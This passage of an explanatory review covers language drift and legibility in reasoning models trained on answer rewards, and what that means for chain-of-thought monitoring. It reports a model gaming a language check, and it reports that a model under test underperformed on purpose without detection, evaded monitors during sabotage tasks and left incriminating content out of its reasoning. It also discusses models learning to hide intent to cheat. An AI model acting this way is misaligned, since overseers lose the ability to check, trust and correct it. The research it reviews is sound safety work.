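| *GRPO Beyond English* | Reward for the question's language against reward for English | Five models, 1B to 8B | 1.3 to 4.1 on average, more for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili |
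| Li and colleagues | Blocking English in Chinese answers | QwQ-32B-Preview | 5.6 on MATH500, a gain on Gaokao Cloze |
| Qi and colleagues | Forced opening sentence against an instruction | Six models, 1.5B to 32B | 2 to 15 on AIME, from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 7 on MGSM |
| Zhao and colleagues | Forced opening sentence against an instruction | Eight models, 1.5B to 70B | 2 to 22 in Yoruba, gains in some other cases |
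| Wu and colleagues | Forced opening word or phrase against none | polyGRPO model, 7B | 1.6 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Fine-tuning and language reward against the original model reasoning in English | Two models, 3B and 7B | From a gain of 5 to a loss of 12 over six tests |

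## Language drift and what happens to properties the reward leaves out

A reward for correct answers leaves out several properties that people want in a chain of thought. They want it to stay in one language, to be clear, to contain the steps that led to the answer, and sometimes to be short. Some theoretical work predicts that training will weaken these properties, and a paper from October 2026 argues that keeping a model close to human language necessarily limits its accuracy. The experiments on language support the prediction mainly where a property left out of the reward interferes with correct answers. The argument about accuracy depends on a definition of drift that is only loosely related to readability.

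### Side effects and gamed measures

M-Thinker's Thai solution full of Chinese and English looks much like the mixed text from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but M-Thinker produced it because it had learned to exploit a language check. R1-Zero's reward included nothing about language, so its mixing was a side effect of training for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, mention the same distinction between reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward, and negative side effects, which occur when designers leave out a feature that seemed irrelevant but turns out to matter.

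Developers have to look for gamed measures and side effects in different ways. When a model games a measure, the score looks good while the text gets worse, so someone has to compare the score with the text. Nothing measures a side effect, so developers notice it only if they read the output or happen to test for it. The usual remedy for a side effect is to add the neglected property to the reward, but the model can then game the new measure.

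### When properties compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a human gives a robot an objective, and the robot changes the world to score higher on it. The state of the world is a list of L attributes. The human's utility U rises with each of them, but the robot's objective depends on only J of them, where J is less than L.

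The attributes share limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Beyond some point, the robot can therefore increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b_i.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

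Their example is a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective covers only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which gives a utility of 16. As the system moves resources towards the rewarded pair, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

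A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall low enough.

### Whether language fits the model

Here the reward covers correctness but leaves out the share of words in the user's language. If training behaved like the robot, this share would fall to its minimum, zero. Llama's share of Ukrainian nearly did, ending at 0.3%. But R1-Zero's answers to Chinese problems were still more than 99% Chinese after 10,400 training steps, and the Greek model kept reasoning in Greek.

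The assumption about shared resources explains much of this difference. Language consistency competed with correctness in Llama, which was less accurate in Ukrainian, but there was no clear sign of this in the Greek model. QwQ-32B-Preview was both more consistent and more accurate on the Gaokao problems when it could not write English, which can't happen in the theoretical model once resources are fully used.

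Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot eventually gets as close as possible to the best score its objective allows. Reinforcement learning may not, because it stops after a fixed number of steps and can only reinforce what the model writes. The unlimited losses in the second theorem don't fit this case well either, because the share of words in a given language can't fall below zero and a reader can often translate the result.

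A property can also decline without competing with correctness. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two other properties that a reward for answers leaves out. One is causal importance, or how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. They cut each chain of thought short at successive points, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its original answer with that after the full chain. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning.

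The other property is sufficiency, or whether the reasoning alone is enough to identify the answer. To test it, they removed the answer from the chain and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. Yu and colleagues point out that this test is lenient, because a chain can pass it with steps missing.

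Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for correct answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well or better, so the reasoning apparently wasn't helping. The reward did not require the reasoning to be useful, and the model lost no accuracy when it became vague.

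Training on answers can therefore strengthen or weaken a property that the reward leaves out. As with language mixing, the direction depends on how the property correlates with correct answers, and a property unrelated to them can drift either way.

### Adding the missing property to the reward

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the objective leaves out, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. The KL penalty is a crude version of this because it discourages all changes in the model's wording, including useful ones.

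The other remedy is for the human to revise the objective at regular intervals. The human should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of shared resources used:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so revenue is the right thing to reward. Once revenue passes 5 and diversity falls below it, diversity has the higher sensitivity and the human should reward it instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that switching in this way improves utility as long as the robot wastes no resources and doesn't move too far between revisions.

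DeepSeek's researchers made this kind of revision when they added a language reward after seeing R1-Zero's output. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes another. Mellum 2 is a 12-billion-parameter coding model from JetBrains, the programming-software company. It has a Thinking version that reasons before answering and an Instruct version that should answer briefly. During an early reinforcement learning run, the Instruct model began to reason at length inside its answers, with sentences such as "Wait, perhaps I missed a case."

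The reward had covered correctness but not brevity, so JetBrains added a penalty for using listed words that tend to mark verbose reasoning, including "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The penalty cut a correct response's reward in three steps as the number of these words rose. A wrong response earned nothing by avoiding them. DeepSeek had counted some of the same words as signs of reflection in R1-Zero, so whether they are a fault depends on what the model is for.

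The penalty stayed mild because JetBrains compared each reward with the average of the others in the group and didn't divide by the standard deviation. For example, if four responses are all correct and the penalty cuts one reward from 1 to 0.8, that response has an advantage of −0.2. Under standard GRPO, it would be −1.73.

| Mathematics responses near the end of training | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
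|---|---|---|
| Listed words per response | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Listed words per 1,000 characters | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The count fell by 92% and the rate per 1,000 characters fell by 72%, which implies that average response length dropped from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. A model could have avoided the listed words and still reasoned at length, but the shorter responses suggest that it mostly did not. Kojic and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of the two runs, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown.

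### Measuring drift from human language

A model's wording can become strange without any change of language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. Sullivan and Koller call this movement away from ordinary usage "language drift" and ask whether a reward for correct answers is enough to allow it.

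They treat human language as a probability distribution P over chains of thought and answers to a question x, and the model as another distribution π. Drift is the average KL divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

No one can calculate P, but the proofs assume only that it exists. Drift depends on the order of the two distributions. With P first, it is large when the model rarely writes things that people write, but it can be small even when the model writes things that people would not.

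For example, a model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose half of all human solutions to a problem use algebra and half use trial and error. A second model writes the algebraic solutions exactly as people do but uses trial and error only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 6.2, although everything it writes is readable.

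Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about this quantity. In the first, they model reinforcement learning as any sequence of versions of a model in which the expected reward never falls. Drift then has no upper limit:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{RL}})=\infty$$

For the proof, Sullivan and Koller blend the starting model with one that always writes the least human-like chain of thought possible, followed by the correct answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward doesn't fall, and human text becomes less and less likely. When the starting model has 1% of the weight, drift is about 4.6 higher than at the start, and at 0.01% it is about 9.2 higher. The proof shows that a reward for answers allows a model to drift this way, but they are clear that the reward doesn't cause it to.

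The second theorem covers supervised fine-tuning, modelled as a sequence in which the fit to a fixed set of example texts never gets worse. For any such set there is a finite limit γ:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{SFT}})\le\gamma<\infty$$

Fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to the examples, including their chains of thought, which limits how far the model can move away from them. This limit depends on the examples and the starting model and could be very high, so a particular fine-tuned model may drift further than a particular model trained by reinforcement learning.

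The third theorem concerns the price of preventing drift. Let R(π) be the expected reward. For every limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon}R(\pi)$$

A perfect model gives zero probability to the wrong answers people sometimes write, which makes the divergence between the model and people's writing infinite. Any model with limited drift is therefore imperfect, and mixing in a little of the perfect model would raise its reward. If the model already had the highest reward possible within the drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

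### Testing drift on school arithmetic

To see whether drift occurs in practice, Sullivan and Koller took three models that had only been pretrained (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and trained them on the GSM8K word problems, which are hard for models this small and come with human-written solutions to imitate. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, using DAPO, and separately with supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds for each.

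The researchers couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then tried to guess the answer from each fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The method follows earlier tests, including one in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

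The legibility columns below give the score after reinforcement learning minus the score after fine-tuning, so a negative number means the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting first and last answers | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
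| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Same, read by other seeds of the model (best versions) | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Each difference is the area between two curves over the ten cut-off points. If each step between cut-offs is one unit wide, −0.24 is an average gap of two to three percentage points in how often the readers guessed the answer.

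Before training, the models often answered the question and then invented more questions, and the scoring program counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was already right on 41% of problems, so about two-thirds of its improvement could come from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a task is new to the model, because the model then has to discover new behaviour, and its wording changes in the process.

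Three models are weak support for that conclusion, since Qwen's pretraining also differed from the others'. The Korean experiment by Park and colleagues is loosely consistent with it, since Qwen2.5-1.5B largely switched away from Korean only when training included harder problems. But English may also have had a larger advantage on those problems. Training one model on several problem sets of increasing difficulty, all in one language, would be a better test.

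The measure may also be biased against unfamiliar wording, even if a person could follow it easily. The fine-tuned models imitated GSM8K's own solutions, and the models acting as readers may have seen many solutions like them.

The samples in the paper are all in English and mostly readable. After reinforcement learning, Llama answered a question about the price of grooming a dog by writing that the dog cost $100, which was the price of the grooming. It still reached the right answer of $70. Other samples repeat phrases from the question at length. The fine-tuned models also made mistakes, such as Gemma's claim that 15 − 15 = 5. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this drift is much milder than the drift in some text from the largest models.

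In the last row of the table, the readers were copies of the same model trained in the same way with different seeds. Llama and Gemma copies trained by reinforcement learning followed one another's reasoning less well than fine-tuned copies did, so each run had probably developed its own habits. A developer can't assume that one model will understand another's reasoning just because the two had the same training.

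### Whether readable reasoning must cost accuracy

Sullivan and Koller suggest that their third theorem may explain why DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance. The theorem doesn't show this, because the drift it requires can come entirely from the answers.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever their reasoning, and a model writes the same chains of thought with the same frequencies but is right more often. Its drift is about 0.14 at 99% accuracy, 0.37 at 99.9%, and 1.06 at 99.9999%. Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the language of the reasoning never changes. The proof also allows the perfect model to use any chains of thought, including clear ones in a single language.

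Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift can come from the answers alone but say it is still language drift. They argue that if a model reasoned as people do on a problem they usually get wrong, yet gave the right answer, it would be attaching correct answers to faulty arguments, so its words would no longer mean what they seem to. That is a fair concern for a model that makes correct and faulty arguments as often as people do. But a model could instead write the rare correct argument, or find a new one and explain it in ordinary words. Its drift would be high because it no longer made the common mistakes.

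The theorem also doesn't show how much a given limit on drift reduces accuracy. The gain from allowing more drift could be only a hundredth of a percentage point. Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how steep the tradeoff is, and their experiment doesn't test this theorem.

In any case, a language reward doesn't limit drift. A model could earn DeepSeek's full language reward by writing only Chinese, answer every question correctly, and still have infinite drift by this definition. Sullivan and Koller themselves doubt that language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people switch languages too.

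Some evidence suggests that reasoning can become easier to check without a loss of accuracy. When Yu and colleagues rewarded causal importance and sufficiency as well as correct answers, both properties improved and accuracy matched that of training on answers alone. A little fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning also helped. They worked with small models and puzzles, so the result may not hold for harder problems, but it shows that clearer reasoning does not always make a model less accurate.

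Another approach leaves the original reasoning unchanged. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) suggested developing a method to turn unreadable solutions into readable ones, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes up a similar idea. In the 2026 paper, one model solves the problem and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer, so the solver doesn't have to give up accuracy for readability. The rewritten solution is useful for checking the answer, but someone who wants to know how the solver reached it would still need the original reasoning.

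### Unreadable reasoning and monitoring

Monitorability is how well a person or an automated system can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why today's reasoning models can be monitored this way. First, in an ordinary Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Second, the model has learned from pretraining to use words much as people do, so the text is usually understandable.

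Reinforcement learning on answers could weaken that second condition. In older methods, people wrote or judged nearly all the material that shaped a model. Korbak and colleagues warn that training on answers lacks this human influence and may stop favouring legible text, especially as developers do more of this training. The language mixing in R1-Zero is an early and fairly harmless case, since anyone who reads both Chinese and English can follow it.

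Sullivan and Koller reproduce a more extreme passage that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. It contains fragments such as "Ear illusions." They also report that Jose (2025) found unreadable passages inside otherwise valid reasoning from leading models, and that removing these passages considerably lowered performance. This may mean that the models were using the passages, but removing any text that a model expects could also disrupt it. Removing readable text of the same length for comparison would help distinguish these explanations.

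The amount of unreadable text can depend on how a company runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA questions, using the same code but a different hosting provider. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% scored above 7 in the original. Both tests used the same model, so training alone can't explain the difference, and at least some of the unreadable text in the original test probably came from the hosting.

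Training settings also affect how legible the reasoning is. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training distilled R1 models on mathematics with various sampling temperatures, KL terms and length limits. Several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, produced accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and if they don't harm the answer, the reward doesn't discourage them.

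A chain of thought can be in flawless English and still leave out what a monitor needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly whether the text contains the reasoning behind the output.

OpenAI's newest widely released model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to have a problem of this second kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and a reward for staying in English would not correct that omission. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text,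 and it doesn't mention language mixing or drift among its findings.

Changes in a model's design are a separate concern. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation between written words. The safety experts it quotes worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque.

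### Rewarding the form of reasoning

Many safety researchers advise against rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to stop writing this but still cheat. A language reward also acts on the chain of thought, so it may carry the same risk.

Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to shorten its reasoning or write it in a certain style, like training on the reasoning's content, might make the reasoning a less faithful record. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* goes further, cautioning that any pressure on the chain of thought, even pressure to be legible, may limit performance and encourage a model to hide its intent.

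A language reward may carry less risk than a penalty for mentioning cheating, which directly discourages the model from revealing information that a monitor needs. The language reward scores an admission of cheating in Thai the same as a harmless remark in Thai, so it gives the model no direct incentive to conceal anything.

A language reward could still do harm indirectly. A model that reasons poorly in Thai might write fewer steps and do more of its reasoning internally, or produce Thai text that has little to do with how it reaches the answer. The Greek researchers found that their draft reward gave the full score to fluent filler with no calculation, so a reward for form can at least encourage empty reasoning. Penalties for length or for particular words are more obviously dangerous, because a model can avoid them by leaving out steps.

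The experiments on language rewards measured accuracy and the language of the text but offer little evidence on whether the answers still depended on the reasoning. The causal-importance test from Yu and colleagues could provide that evidence. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a language reward and one without, and cut their chains of thought short at the same points. If the rewarded copy's answers changed less, the reward would have made its reasoning easier to read but less informative.
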